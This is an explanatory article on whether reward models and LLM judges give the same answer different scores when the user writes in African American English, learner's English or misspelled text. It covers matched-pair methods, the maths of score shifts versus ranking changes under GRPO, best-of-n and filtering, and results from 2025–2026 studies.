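# Do Reward Models Score Identical Answers Differently Depending on the User's Writing?

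## How answers are scored, and what non-standard writing is

A chatbot is a language model, a program that writes by predicting likely continuations of a text. Once it can write, its developers train it further using scores. Another model takes the user's question and the chatbot's answer and returns a number for how good or how safe the answer is, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score should depend on the answer and on what the user wanted. It may also depend on how the user writes, so that the same answer gets a lower score after a question written in African American English, in a learner's English or with spelling mistakes. Most direct tests of this possibility date from 2025 and 2026.

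### From comparisons to a trained model

The process, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with raters, who see a prompt and two answers and pick the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some also ask raters how strongly they prefer the winner. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale for this, but training used only which answer won. The developer and the company that supplies the raters agree on annotation guidelines, which are long written instructions that cover many corner cases. Many teams have another language model choose instead of people.

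The resulting records are the preference data. The chosen answer in a record is only better than the one it was compared with, and both may be wrong. Outsiders can rarely check how raters made their choices. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. This matters because raters and their guidelines could be one source of a scoring difference between dialects.

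Developers then fit a reward model to the records. It is usually a language model with a new last layer, which outputs a single number where the old one picked the next word. Call that number r(x, y), where x is the prompt, including what the user wrote (the user turn), and y is an answer. The fitting uses the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical formula for contests between two players, which turns a gap in scores into a chance of winning:

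P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here y⁺ is the answer the rater chose and y⁻ the one the rater rejected. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a chance of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Training tries to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as making this loss small, averaged over all the records:

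−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points lower. Pairs scored in the wrong order therefore change the model most during training. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so anything that shifts both equally does not change it.

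In the last stage, developers use the reward model's scores to train the chatbot, which is called the policy at this stage. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes similar answers more or less probable depending on the score. Developers also use scores without reinforcement learning. They can have a model write several answers and keep the highest-scoring one, remove low-scoring examples from a training set, or compare finished models by the scores their answers get.

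Some developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The trained model can still be used to score an answer. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the trained model gives the answer and the probability that the model gave it before this training. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English, including five trained with DPO. Even on mainstream text, the 17 models gave the better answer the higher score only between 70% and 89% of the time.

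An LLM judge also evaluates answers, but it is a general language model with no special layer and often no special training. It is given the question, the answer and grading instructions in plain words, and it replies in words. A pointwise judge grades one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two. Lambert describes a similar choice for human raters, between rating single answers and ranking several. The order of the two answers can affect a pairwise judge's verdict, so careful testers run each pair in both orders.

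### Dialect, learner's English and low-literacy spelling

Linguists define a dialect by features that occur together across a group of speakers, as Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022) note in *Multi-VALUE*. By that definition, mainstream English, the variety that schools teach and most publications use, is also a dialect. Its higher standing has social causes unrelated to its grammar.

African American English (AAE, also called AAVE or AAL) is by far the most studied dialect in this field. *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) repeats a 1997 estimate of nearly 33 million speakers, including about 80% of African Americans, and describes several of the dialect's rules. Under copula deletion, a speaker may leave out "is" or "are" in the present tense: "We better than before." Under negative concord, a negated verb also takes a negative object if the object is indefinite ("a camera", not "the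 camera"), as in "He don't have no camera." The word "been" can place an event in the distant past, so "He been ate" means that he ate a long time ago.

A dialect has its own rules and is not a set of errors, so people can make mistakes in it. A speaker of African American English (AAE) may drop the possessive ending and say "Rolanda bed", but the ending stays on in a brand name like Reese's Pieces, and software that strips it there produces incorrect AAE. Spelling can follow the dialect too, so an unusual spelling is not always a mistake. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) looked at 31 respellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't" and "talmbout" for "talking about". Of these, 30 were at least as closely tied to the African American part of their Twitter data as to the rest, most of them far more closely.

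Other writing differs from mainstream English for other reasons. For the message "My sister is sick and she doesn't have any insurance", a speaker of AAE might write "My sister sick and she don't have no insurance", which follows the rules of the dialect. Someone learning English might try to write the mainstream sentence but make mistakes, as in "My sister is sick and she not have the insurance". Someone who speaks English fluently but has had little schooling might write "my sistar is sik and she dosent have enny inshurence", where the grammar is mainstream and only the spelling is wrong.

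Different kinds of non-standard writing can look alike. A learner whose first language is Russian, which has no "is" in the present tense, may also write "My sister sick". But it would be a mistake to treat these kinds as one thing, or any of them as random typing noise. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave language models reasoning problems in several altered forms. Rewording the problems in AAE lowered accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, while scrambling characters or translating into other languages lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. These figures measure how well models solve problems, not how reward models score answers, but they are a reason not to apply a result from one kind of non-standard writing to another without testing it.

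### How researchers make matched pairs

To find out whether wording alone changes a score, researchers need pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in mainstream English and one in non-standard writing. The main collections of these pairs cover only dialects. Researchers have built them using several methods, each with different flaws.

The cheapest way to produce text in African American English (AAE) is to rewrite standard English by rule. The VALUE software labels each word's part of speech and grammatical role, checks whether an AAE rule applies, and edits the sentence. A dictionary of 1,988 word pairs, extracted from tweets and cleaned by hand, supplies vocabulary and spelling. Three AAE speakers from Atlanta judged the grammatical edits in 2,556 sentence pairs. Depending on the rule, at least two of the three accepted 91.4% to 97.9% of the edits, and all three accepted 57.9% to 85.3%.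 Their agreement was modest (0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Ziems and colleagues warn that the software applies as many dialect features as it can, so the result may look exaggerated. Real speakers vary how much dialect they use depending on the company and the occasion.

Multi-VALUE extends the method to 189 features and 50 dialects, taken from eWAVE, an atlas of English varieties compiled by linguists. Of the 72 speakers who checked the output, only one spoke urban African American English. All 92 rules with enough judgments were more than 81% accurate, and 55 were perfect. But whole questions were less reliable. Speakers accepted 82.7% of the altered questions in Chicano English and 66.1% in Indian English, where the software makes more changes per sentence. Errors accumulate, so if each edit has an independent 95% chance of being right, a passage with 20 edits has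 about a 36% chance of containing no errors. For Chicano English, the software altered only 21.6% of the questions, so an average over the full set would mostly compare identical texts.

A third tool, PhonATe, respells words according to ten rules of AAE pronunciation. Mire and colleagues report that, in its validation, linguistics students who speak AAE rated its output on social media posts 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning and 3.01 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues ran VALUE and then PhonATe over 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and the output was worse on these longer texts. For example, "Lift each other up" became "lift eat otha up", and "types of financial crimes" became "tops of financial crimes". The converted text also wasn't very much like AAE. Software that estimates how closely a text matches African American usage gave the better answers 0.06 before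 conversion and 0.10 after, compared with 0.39 for real AAE tweets.

The low naturalness rating is a serious weakness for any study that uses such text. When a reward model gives "lift eat otha up" a low score, it may be reacting to AAE or to garbled English that nobody writes, and we can't tell which from the score alone. A lower score for garbled English would be reasonable. Short prompts often come through well ("What my partner iPhone PIN?") or do not change at all ("Divide 45 by 9"), while an answer of several sentences accumulates mangled words. A test that alters only the user turn is therefore more reliable than one that also rewrites the answers.

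Human rewriting avoids the garbled text that rule-based conversion can produce. Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*, paid crowd workers to rewrite 2,019 real AAE tweets in mainstream English. In a sample of 156 pairs, native speakers found the same intent in 90%, and people who switch between the two varieties found it in 95%. The AAE tweets are authentic, which rule-based text cannot be. But the workers also spelled out acronyms, so the mainstream versions differ in tidiness as well as dialect. Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, told their annotators to avoid unnecessary changes and keep profanity, and they checked tone separately from meaning. The larger difficulty is that tweets are not requests to a chatbot, so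 Mire and colleagues had to leave the prompt blank when they scored texts from both collections.

ReDial, introduced in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, comes closer to real use. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning. For example, "John is raising money for a school trip" became "John been raisin' money fo' a school trip". Other speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and non-speakers checked that they kept every number and condition. Each problem has a known correct answer, so a change of meaning would be detectable. However, the paired versions can differ in tone as well as dialect. The mainstream version of the school-trip problem opens "Given a mathematics problem, determine the answer", while the AAE version opens "Bet, so here's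 whatsup". A difference in score could therefore reflect the casual tone as much as the dialect.

Lin and colleagues also rewrote the mainstream problems using VALUE-style rules. Even the heaviest rule-based rewriting lowered models' accuracy less than the human rewrites did, so artificial text can't be assumed to always overstate the effect of dialect. It may add a penalty for garbled wording while missing the phrasings that lower models' accuracy most.

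More recently, researchers have asked language models to do the rewriting. *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o three sample translations per dialect, and *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) used a prompt that listed 13 rules of AAE. The text reads more smoothly, but Lin and colleagues object that the model may introduce the same biases being studied. The atlas behind many of these rules also has problems. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) had native speakers, linguists where possible, re-rate the atlas's features for eight national varieties of English other than standard American. Their ratings of what users write matched the atlas for only 34% of features. For some varieties, the raters also thought a chatbot should avoid up to 90% of the features in its own answers.

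Yang checked two of the collections with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. On a scale where unrelated texts averaged 0.41, Multi-VALUE pairs scored above 0.98 and the tweet pairs scored 0.92. However, tweets with randomly swapped characters scored 0.956, so a high score can rule out large differences in meaning but not small ones, such as "tops" for "types".

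## What a difference in score means, and when it is an error

Researchers can attach the same answer to both prompts in a matched pair and compare the scores. Suppose an answer gets 2.0 after a question in mainstream English and 1.5 after the same question in African American English (AAE). The half-point difference, which appears to come from the user's dialect, means little on its own. Its effect depends on whether the other possible answers also scored half a point lower after the AAE question, and on what the developer does with the scores.

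### Scores under different prompts share no fixed scale

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the gap between two answers to the same prompt. Take a trained reward model r and make a second one, r′, that adds a constant c(x) to every score. The constant may differ from prompt to prompt but not from answer to answer:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

The constant cancels out in the gap, so the two models have exactly the same loss on any set of preference data. Lambert makes this point for a single constant added everywhere. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, make it for a separate constant per prompt, and call the Bradley–Terry model underdetermined for this reason. A reward model could take half a point off every answer to a question written in AAE and still fit the raters' choices just as well. More comparisons between answers to the same prompt would not correct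 this, and the usual accuracy benchmarks would not reveal it, because they make the same kind of comparison.

For some scorers, training or a stated scale constrains the level of the scores as well as the gaps between them. Training on ratings of single answers penalizes a reward model for getting the level wrong. If raters gave two answers 2.0 and 1.0, predictions of 1.5 and 0.5 have the right gap, but each has a squared error of 0.25. An LLM judge that grades from 1 to 10 uses a stated scale, so a lower grade after a question written in dialect does, on its face, mean a worse answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a training method that also fixes the level, though that level does not measure quality. A DPO model's scores compare two sets of probabilities that each add up to 1, so the possible answers to a prompt cannot all have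 positive scores or all have negative ones.

Developers can also set the level deliberately. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or the lowest of their scores, which makes no sense if each model has its own c(x). They added a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each record, which pulls the pair's average towards zero.

In practice, score levels differ a good deal between prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much of the variation in scores for a set of human-rated answers lay between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. The share was between 34% and 64% for six reward models, and about zero for the human ratings of the same answers. Some of the variation between prompts comes from the answers themselves, since answers to the same prompt resemble each other, and much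 of it remained when the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction. But the scores also varied with prompt length. All 17 released models tested gave lower average scores to answers to the longer half of the single-turn prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while the human ratings of the two halves did not clearly differ. Nobody designed these models to score answers to long prompts lower, and lower scores for questions in dialect could arise in the same unplanned way.

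### Prompt-wide shifts and ranking changes

To see what kind of difference they have, researchers need the scores of several answers under both prompts. For each answer y, let d(y) be the change in its score when only the wording of the prompt changes:

d(y) = r(x_dialect, y) − r(x_mainstream, y)

If d(y) is the same for every answer, the difference is a prompt-wide shift, equivalent to a different c(x). If d(y) varies between answers, the gaps between their scores change. This counts as a ranking change even if the answers stay in the same order.

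If two answers, A and B, score 2.0 and 1.0 after the mainstream question, the gap is 1.0 and the predicted chance that a rater would pick A is σ(1.0), or 0.73. If they score 1.5 and 0.5 after the dialect question, both have lost half a point, but the gap and the predicted chance are unchanged. If they instead score 1.2 and 1.4, A has lost 0.8 and B has gained 0.4, so the gap is −0.2 and the chance drops to 0.45. The average of these two changes, called the shift here, is also −0.2, which leaves −0.6 for A and +0.6 for B. Real measurements will usually combine a shift with changes specific to each answer, as in this last case.

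If raters prefer A whichever way the user writes, the training loss on this pair is 0.31 under the mainstream prompt, stays at 0.31 after the shift, and rises to 0.80 after the ranking change. So preference data can correct a ranking change if it contains enough questions in dialect and raters judged the answers to them well.

A test that scores only one answer per prompt cannot tell the two cases apart. Scoring only A would give a drop of 0.5 in one case and 0.8 in the other, and neither number shows what happened to B. Interpreting a difference also requires knowing how much scores change under any rewording. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had a language model paraphrase prompts, the choice of paraphrase accounted for between 1% and 5% of the variance in the scores of seven reward models, or roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for a single answer. A difference of this size in one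 dialect pair is not evidence of a dialect effect, but the same difference averaged over hundreds of pairs would be.

### Uses in which a shift cancels

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a way of training the policy that samples several answers to one prompt and rewards each relative to the others. Each answer gets an advantage, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, write as follows, leaving aside a tiny number that prevents division by zero:

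advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Adding a constant to every score raises rᵢ and the mean by the same amount and doesn't change the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. In the example, with A and B as the whole group, the mainstream scores have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1. After the shift, the mean is 1.0 and the advantages are the same. After the ranking change, the mean is 1.3 and the standard deviation is 0.1, which gives A an advantage of −1 and B an advantage of +1, so the policy learns to give B to people who write in dialect.

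Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it pushed as hard towards B for a lead of 0.2 points as it had towards A for a lead of 1.0. The scores in a group of two always become +1 and −1, and in larger groups too GRPO rescales narrow and broad spreads of scores to the same width. Hu and colleagues object that this makes training unstable. For dialect, it means that a slight lean in the reward model can affect training as much as a strong one whenever the sampled answers are otherwise about equally good. The division can also hide a change in the scores. If the dialect scores had been 1.2 and 0.7, the chance of preferring A would have fallen from 0.73 to 0.62, but GRPO would have pushed just as hard towards A.

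*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for prompts that mention the user's race or gender. GRPO removes a score shift common to all answers to a prompt, but not a preference for some answers over others. If a reward model gives higher scores to a warm tone for one group and to a plain list for another, the policy will learn to answer the groups differently, even though training standardises each prompt's scores.

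Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, so adding the same constant to every score does not change which answer it keeps. It keeps A under the mainstream prompt and after the shift, but B after the ranking change.

The same cancellation holds for the policy that reinforcement learning is aiming at. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, called the reference model, π_ref. They measure the drift with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this trade-off has a known form:

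π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c(x) to every reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the policy doesn't change. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that two reward functions differing only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal policy.

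If A and B are the only possible answers, equally likely at the start, and β = 1, the best policy gives A 73% of the time both under the mainstream prompt and after the shift, but 45% of the time after the ranking change. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the contrast is wider, and the best policy gives A more than 99.9% of the time in the first two cases and 12% in the third. Training moves towards this best policy, but a developer may stop well before reaching it. The reference model's answers also depend on the prompt, so they may already differ for dialect questions before a reward model is used.

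### Uses in which it does not cancel

Many developers use scores to decide which examples to train on. *LLMSR@XLLM25*, a 2025 system for structured reasoning, kept training examples whose reward-model score was above 0. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a data-curation tool, averages an LLM judge's grades for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and its sample configuration sets the threshold at 0.7. These thresholds are the same for every prompt, so the full value of c(x) affects whether an answer passes.

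Suppose a filter keeps answers that score 1.8 or more. Under the mainstream prompt, it keeps A and drops B. After the shift, A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, so the filter drops both. It also drops both after the ranking change, when A scores 1.2 and B scores 1.4. The shift made no difference to GRPO, but here it is as harmful as the ranking change, because in both cases the filter removes the dialect question and its answers from the training data.

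| | Mainstream prompt | Dialect prompt, shift only | Dialect prompt, ranking change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of A and B | 2.0 and 1.0 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.2 and 1.4 |
| Chance of preferring A | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| GRPO advantages of A and B | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 | −1 and +1 |
| Best of the two | A | A | B |
| Filter at 1.8 | keeps A | keeps neither | keeps neither |
| Average score | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

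Filters on whole preference pairs can fail in the same way. *CuratorKIT* keeps a pair only if the chosen answer scores above a threshold and the rejected one scores below it. A downward shift in scores therefore removes pairs whose chosen answer no longer passes the threshold, and an upward shift removes pairs whose rejected answer now does. *R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) filters prompts by the quality of the rejected answer and the gap in reward between the chosen and rejected answers. A shift that affects both answers equally leaves the gap unchanged, but it changes the measured quality of the rejected answer if a reward model supplies that measure. Because *R.I.P* treats poor answers as a sign of a poor prompt, a reward model that gives lower scores when the question is in AAE would make those questions look like bad ones.

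One obvious fix is to subtract each prompt's average score before filtering. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) does something similar for another purpose, by comparing each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt. But the subtraction can also make the selected answers worse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top 30% of a pool of answers, first by raw score and then after subtracting the average score of separately generated answers to each prompt. The order of answers within each prompt stayed the same, but human ratings of the selected set fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 4. Some prompts do attract better answers than others, and the raw scores partly reflect this. A developer who removes every difference in level between prompts to protect dialect speakers therefore also loses information about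 answer quality. Removing only the difference between the two versions of a matched prompt would avoid this, but it requires having the matched version.

Fixed cut-offs are unreliable even without dialect. In the same experiments, a threshold that kept 30% of the answers on one half of a dataset kept 26% to 35% on the other half and, for five of the six models, 46% to 60% on a related dataset. It is less clear whether a shift in the selected data harms the final chatbot. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on data chosen by raw scores and by adjusted scores and found no difference between them. But neither model was noticeably better than the one it started from, so the comparison was unlikely to show a difference.

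Averages by user group are affected just as much, and they can mislead about which change is worse for training. A company might compare the mean score of its chatbot's answers to dialect speakers with the mean for everyone else. In the example, the average is 1.5 for the mainstream prompt, 1.0 after the shift and 1.3 after the ranking change. The shift lowers the average more even though it has no effect on GRPO, whereas the ranking change teaches the policy the opposite lesson.

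Other training methods compare rewards across prompts. Hu and colleagues propose standardising over the whole training batch, a thousand or more answers to many questions, instead of within one prompt's group. If the four scores from the shift example (2.0, 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5) form one small batch, their mean is 1.25 and their standard deviation is 0.56. Each answer then gets a lower advantage under the dialect prompt than under the mainstream one: A gets +0.45 instead of +1.34, and B gets −1.34 instead of −0.45.

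This looks worse than it is. The extra push that a constant gives is, on average, nothing:

E[c(x) · ∇ log π(y|x)] = c(x) · ∇ Σ π(y|x) = c(x) · ∇ 1 = 0

∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make answer y more likely. Making one answer more likely makes others less likely, so these changes cancel when summed over all answers, weighted by how often the policy gives them. Demir and colleagues use this fact to justify centring their rewards. A shift that remains after rewards are standardised across the batch therefore adds noise but does not steer the policy towards worse answers for dialect speakers. With a single sampled answer per prompt, which needs less compute and which Hu and colleagues recommend for general chat, a shift can decide whether an update makes a decent answer more or less likely, and this evens out only over many repetitions. The cancellation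 is exact only for the simplest form of the update, and practical methods clip large steps.

Hu and colleagues also describe a variant that subtracts each prompt's group mean first and then divides by the standard deviation of the batch. The subtraction removes the shift, and all four advantages are +1 or −1, as in GRPO. The ranking change remains, but the advantages stay proportional to the score gaps. A gets −0.28 and B gets +0.28 under the dialect prompt, compared with +1.39 and −1.39 under the mainstream one. If a reward model has many small leans, this variant amplifies them less than GRPO does.

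### When the scores ought to be equal

The effects described above don't determine whether a difference in score is an error. To judge that, we need a standard for how the reward model should have scored the answers.

The usual candidate is counterfactual invariance. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, introduced the term for a simple demand, that changing an irrelevant part of the input should not change the prediction. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) states it for reward models. Let Z be the factor that should not matter, and let T(z) be the prompt and answer as they would have been if Z had the value z. The reward model is invariant to Z if

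r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′.

If Z is the dialect of the user turn and the answer stays fixed, this requires r(x_dialect, y) = r(x_mainstream, y) for every answer. Both dialect cases in the worked example fail this condition. A weaker condition requires only that the score gaps between answers stay the same, and only the case where the ranking changes fails it. The weaker condition is enough for a developer who uses GRPO or best-of-n, but anyone who filters by a cut-off needs equal scores. Bradley–Terry training doesn't fix the overall level of the scores for a prompt, so a model could violate the strict condition without having learned any prejudice from its raters.

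*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) defines fairness using preference probabilities, which don't change when the scores of all answers to a prompt shift by the same amount. Under one definition, demographic parity, the average probability that the model gives to the human-preferred answer must be about the same for every group. The shift example passes, at 0.73 for both prompts, and the ranking change fails by 0.28. Because the definition uses averages, a model could pass even if it underrated the better answer for dialect speakers on medical questions, as long as it overrated it enough on cookery questions. Even the paper's definition of counterfactual fairness compares group averages, not two versions of one person's prompt.

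They also separate sensitive attributes, such as gender and race, which should not influence the result, from unrestricted attributes, such as age or education, which may influence it where the context calls for it. Applied to writing, this distinction groups AAE with the sensitive attributes, because it is tied to race, and low-literacy spelling with the unrestricted ones, because it is tied to schooling. But a reward model is not given the user's race or education, and a single message can carry signs of both.

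Demir and colleagues sort prompts instead of attributes. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the person is black or white, or female or male, and gave each pair one of three labels. A pair is invariant if both versions should get the same advice, depth, tone and assumed ability, with only names and pronouns changed, as with cooking instructions. A pair is dependent if a correct answer needs the demographic information, as when someone asks for notable female filmmakers or when the attribute changes a health risk. A pair is agnostic if a tailored answer and a neutral one are both reasonable, as with advice before a blind date. About 67% of the pairs were invariant, 15% dependent and 18% agnostic.

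If a reward model's ranking changes on an invariant pair, the model has made an error. On a dependent pair, the error may be that the ranking stays the same, since the best answer is different. A ranking change on an agnostic pair doesn't show whether the model is right or wrong. The labels are open to dispute, as Demir and colleagues acknowledge. A language model assigned them using a policy that the researchers wrote with domain experts, under which positively framed requests count as invariant by default. The researchers withhold their scoring rubrics to avoid presenting the labels as settled truth.

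Their prompts also name the group explicitly, whereas a way of writing at most suggests one. Applying the labels to dialect and spelling takes some judgement, and few cases are easy.

### Hard cases

Arithmetic questions are among the easiest cases to judge. The answer to "wats 15% of 80" is 12, whether the user asks it with that spelling, in AAE or in standard English. If the spelling raises a wrong answer's score relative to the right one's, the reward model has made an error under any theory of fairness. This standard applies only to correctness, so a preference between a bare "12" and four lines of working could still reasonably depend on what the user seems to want.

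The test also fails when a misspelling makes the question ambiguous. "What do I need for weeding" may come from a gardener, or from someone who is getting married and has typed one wrong letter. An answer that covers both meanings, or asks which one the user intended, should score higher here than it would after the correctly spelled question about a wedding, because the two prompts don't contain the same information. A study that includes many such pairs will count sensible caution as bias.

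A prompt written in dialect can seem ambiguous to a mainstream reader but be clear to anyone who speaks the dialect. Suppose a pill must be taken on an empty stomach and a user writes "He been ate. Can he take it now?" In African American English, this means that he ate a long time ago, so the answer is probably yes. A reward model that has not learned this usage may treat this as meaning that he has just eaten, and give the higher score to an answer that tells him to wait. The people who check matched pairs therefore need to include speakers of the dialect.

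When the user is learning English, whether the two versions call for different answers depends mostly on the request. If someone writes "she not have the insurance" and asks for corrections, the pair is dependent, because a good answer points out a mistake that the mainstream version doesn't contain. If the same person only wants to know where a sister can get treatment, an answer that opens with a grammar lesson is worse than one that doesn't. Demir and colleagues' rubric for invariant pairs marks down unsolicited remarks of this kind about the user's group. If a speaker of AAE writes "she don't have no insurance", the correction would be wrong as well as unwelcome. The right answer also depends on the setting. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tutoring assistant might put learning ahead of doing what the student asks, and an English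 tutor might well correct a mistake that a medical helpline should ignore.

The hardest case is an answer that the user may not be able to read. In the example of the sister without insurance, suppose answer A is a thorough account in long sentences full of terms like "retroactive eligibility", and answer B gives the same facts, including the deadline for applying, in short steps. After a question in fluent mainstream English, A might fairly score 2.0 and B 1.0, if the extra precision is worth having. If the question is instead "my sistar is sik and she dosent have enny inshurence", scores of 1.2 for A and 1.4 for B, the same as in the ranking change above, may be right. Those scores would be an error if the question were in AAE and nothing in it suggested trouble with reading.

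### Adapting to the user, or talking down

The best argument for letting the score depend on signs of low literacy is that a good answer to one person can be a poor answer to another, which is why a reward model takes the prompt as an input. Someone who cannot follow an answer gets nothing from it, so giving everyone the same text does not serve them equally. People who struggle with reading are often embarrassed about it, and some will give up rather than ask for a simpler version. A doctor who notices that a patient is lost but keeps using the same vocabulary, for the sake of equality, is not being fair to that patient. Demir and colleagues, whose main concern is bias, also count it as a failure when a model ignores relevant context and gives an answer too general to help.

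The first argument against scoring answers differently is that a user's writing is poor evidence of how well they read. Bad spelling may come from little schooling, but also from dyslexia, a cracked phone screen or haste, and many people read far better than they spell. Dialect is no evidence of reading ability. A reward model that confuses dialect with bad spelling will treat a large group of fluent readers as if they could not read, and it will do so every time, whereas a human adviser would notice the mistake after a sentence or two. Demir and colleagues call a response paternalistic when it assumes diminished capabilities. Their rubric gives at most 2 out of 4 for assumed ability to an answer that assumes one group is less capable, even if the answer uses no stereotype.

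An answer that is too hard is also easier to put right than one that omits the difficult parts, because users can tell when an answer is too hard but not when it has left out a deadline, a second treatment or a right of appeal. That seems to me the strongest point on this side, and it applies mainly to content rather than wording. Plain wording that keeps all the facts does little harm to a strong reader who gets it by mistake, while leaving facts out harms any reader.

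If that is right, only some ranking changes after low-literacy spelling are errors. A single answer can't show such an error, because an unfavourable response may have a good explanation. Gaebler and colleagues give much the same reason for judging discrimination by comparing answers to altered prompts. Three answers to the same question could show it: one complete and dense, one complete and plain, and one equally plain but missing the deadline. If misspelling the prompt raises the score of the complete plain answer relative to the dense one, the reward model is adapting to the reader. If it also shrinks the complete plain answer's lead over the one without the deadline, the model is penalizing missing facts less when the user spells badly.

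## Tests that change only the user's text

Three studies from 2026 scored the same answers under different versions of a prompt. Yang used questions in African American English (AAE). In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues added typing errors and other clutter to prompts. Demir and colleagues changed only the race or gender that the prompt mentions. All three studies included the same released reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, so some of their results can be compared.

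### The same correct answer after a question in dialect

Yang's test comes closest to showing whether dialect changes a score. It used ReDial, the collection of reasoning problems that AAE speakers rewrote by hand. Each reward model scored the correct answer to a problem twice, once after the mainstream version and once after the AAE version. Yang subtracted the AAE score from the mainstream score, so a positive gap means the answer scored higher after the mainstream version. Ten released models from three developers, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, each scored 1,200 pairs.

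For eight of the ten models, the mean gap differed from zero by more than chance would explain. Five of these scored the answer higher after the mainstream question and three after the AAE question. The last column of the table shows each mean gap divided by the standard deviation of that model's gaps, calculated from Yang's t-statistics.

| Reward model | Mean gap in points | Gap in standard deviations |
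|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.48 | +0.42 |
| AI2 Llama 8B, from base model | +0.41 | +0.35 |
| Skywork Qwen 4B | +0.32 | +0.22 |
| AI2 Llama 70B | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| QRM Llama 8B | +0.01 | +0.14 |
| Skywork Llama 3B | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.02 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.01 |
| QRM Gemma 27B | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| AI2 Llama 8B, from instruct model | −0.19 | −0.31 |
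| Skywork Llama 8B | −0.22 | −0.09 |

The models use very different scales, so points can't be compared directly across rows. QRM's Llama model has a gap of only 0.01 points, but relative to each model's own variation, this is larger than the 0.22-point gap of Skywork's Llama 8B. The gap for AI2's 70B model is barely significant at the usual threshold and would not be significant after correcting for testing ten models.

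Skywork Qwen 8B has the largest mean gap, but if its gaps follow a bell curve, it scored the answer higher after the mainstream question on only about two problems in three, and lower on the rest. A mean gap near zero doesn't rule out that dialect affects a model's scores, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out. Skywork Gemma 27B has a mean gap of −0.03, but its t-statistic implies that the gaps on individual problems have a standard deviation of roughly 3 points, so it often gave the same answer quite different scores after the two versions. Some of this variation would probably appear after any rewording, but Yang's reward test has no mainstream paraphrases to measure how much.

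The direction of the gap also depends on the subject. Pooled over all ten models, the gap was +0.43 points for programming problems, +0.04 for mathematics, −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning. The overall mean of about 0.07 points obscures most of this variation. All four effects are small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation, and the mathematics figure could be due to chance. The models with the widest scales also count most in these averages. Yang writes that the gap changes direction by topic in every model, but the figures given for each subject are pooled. A filter that kept only answers above a fixed score would tend to remove more programming questions in AAE than in mainstream English, and fewer logic and planning questions.

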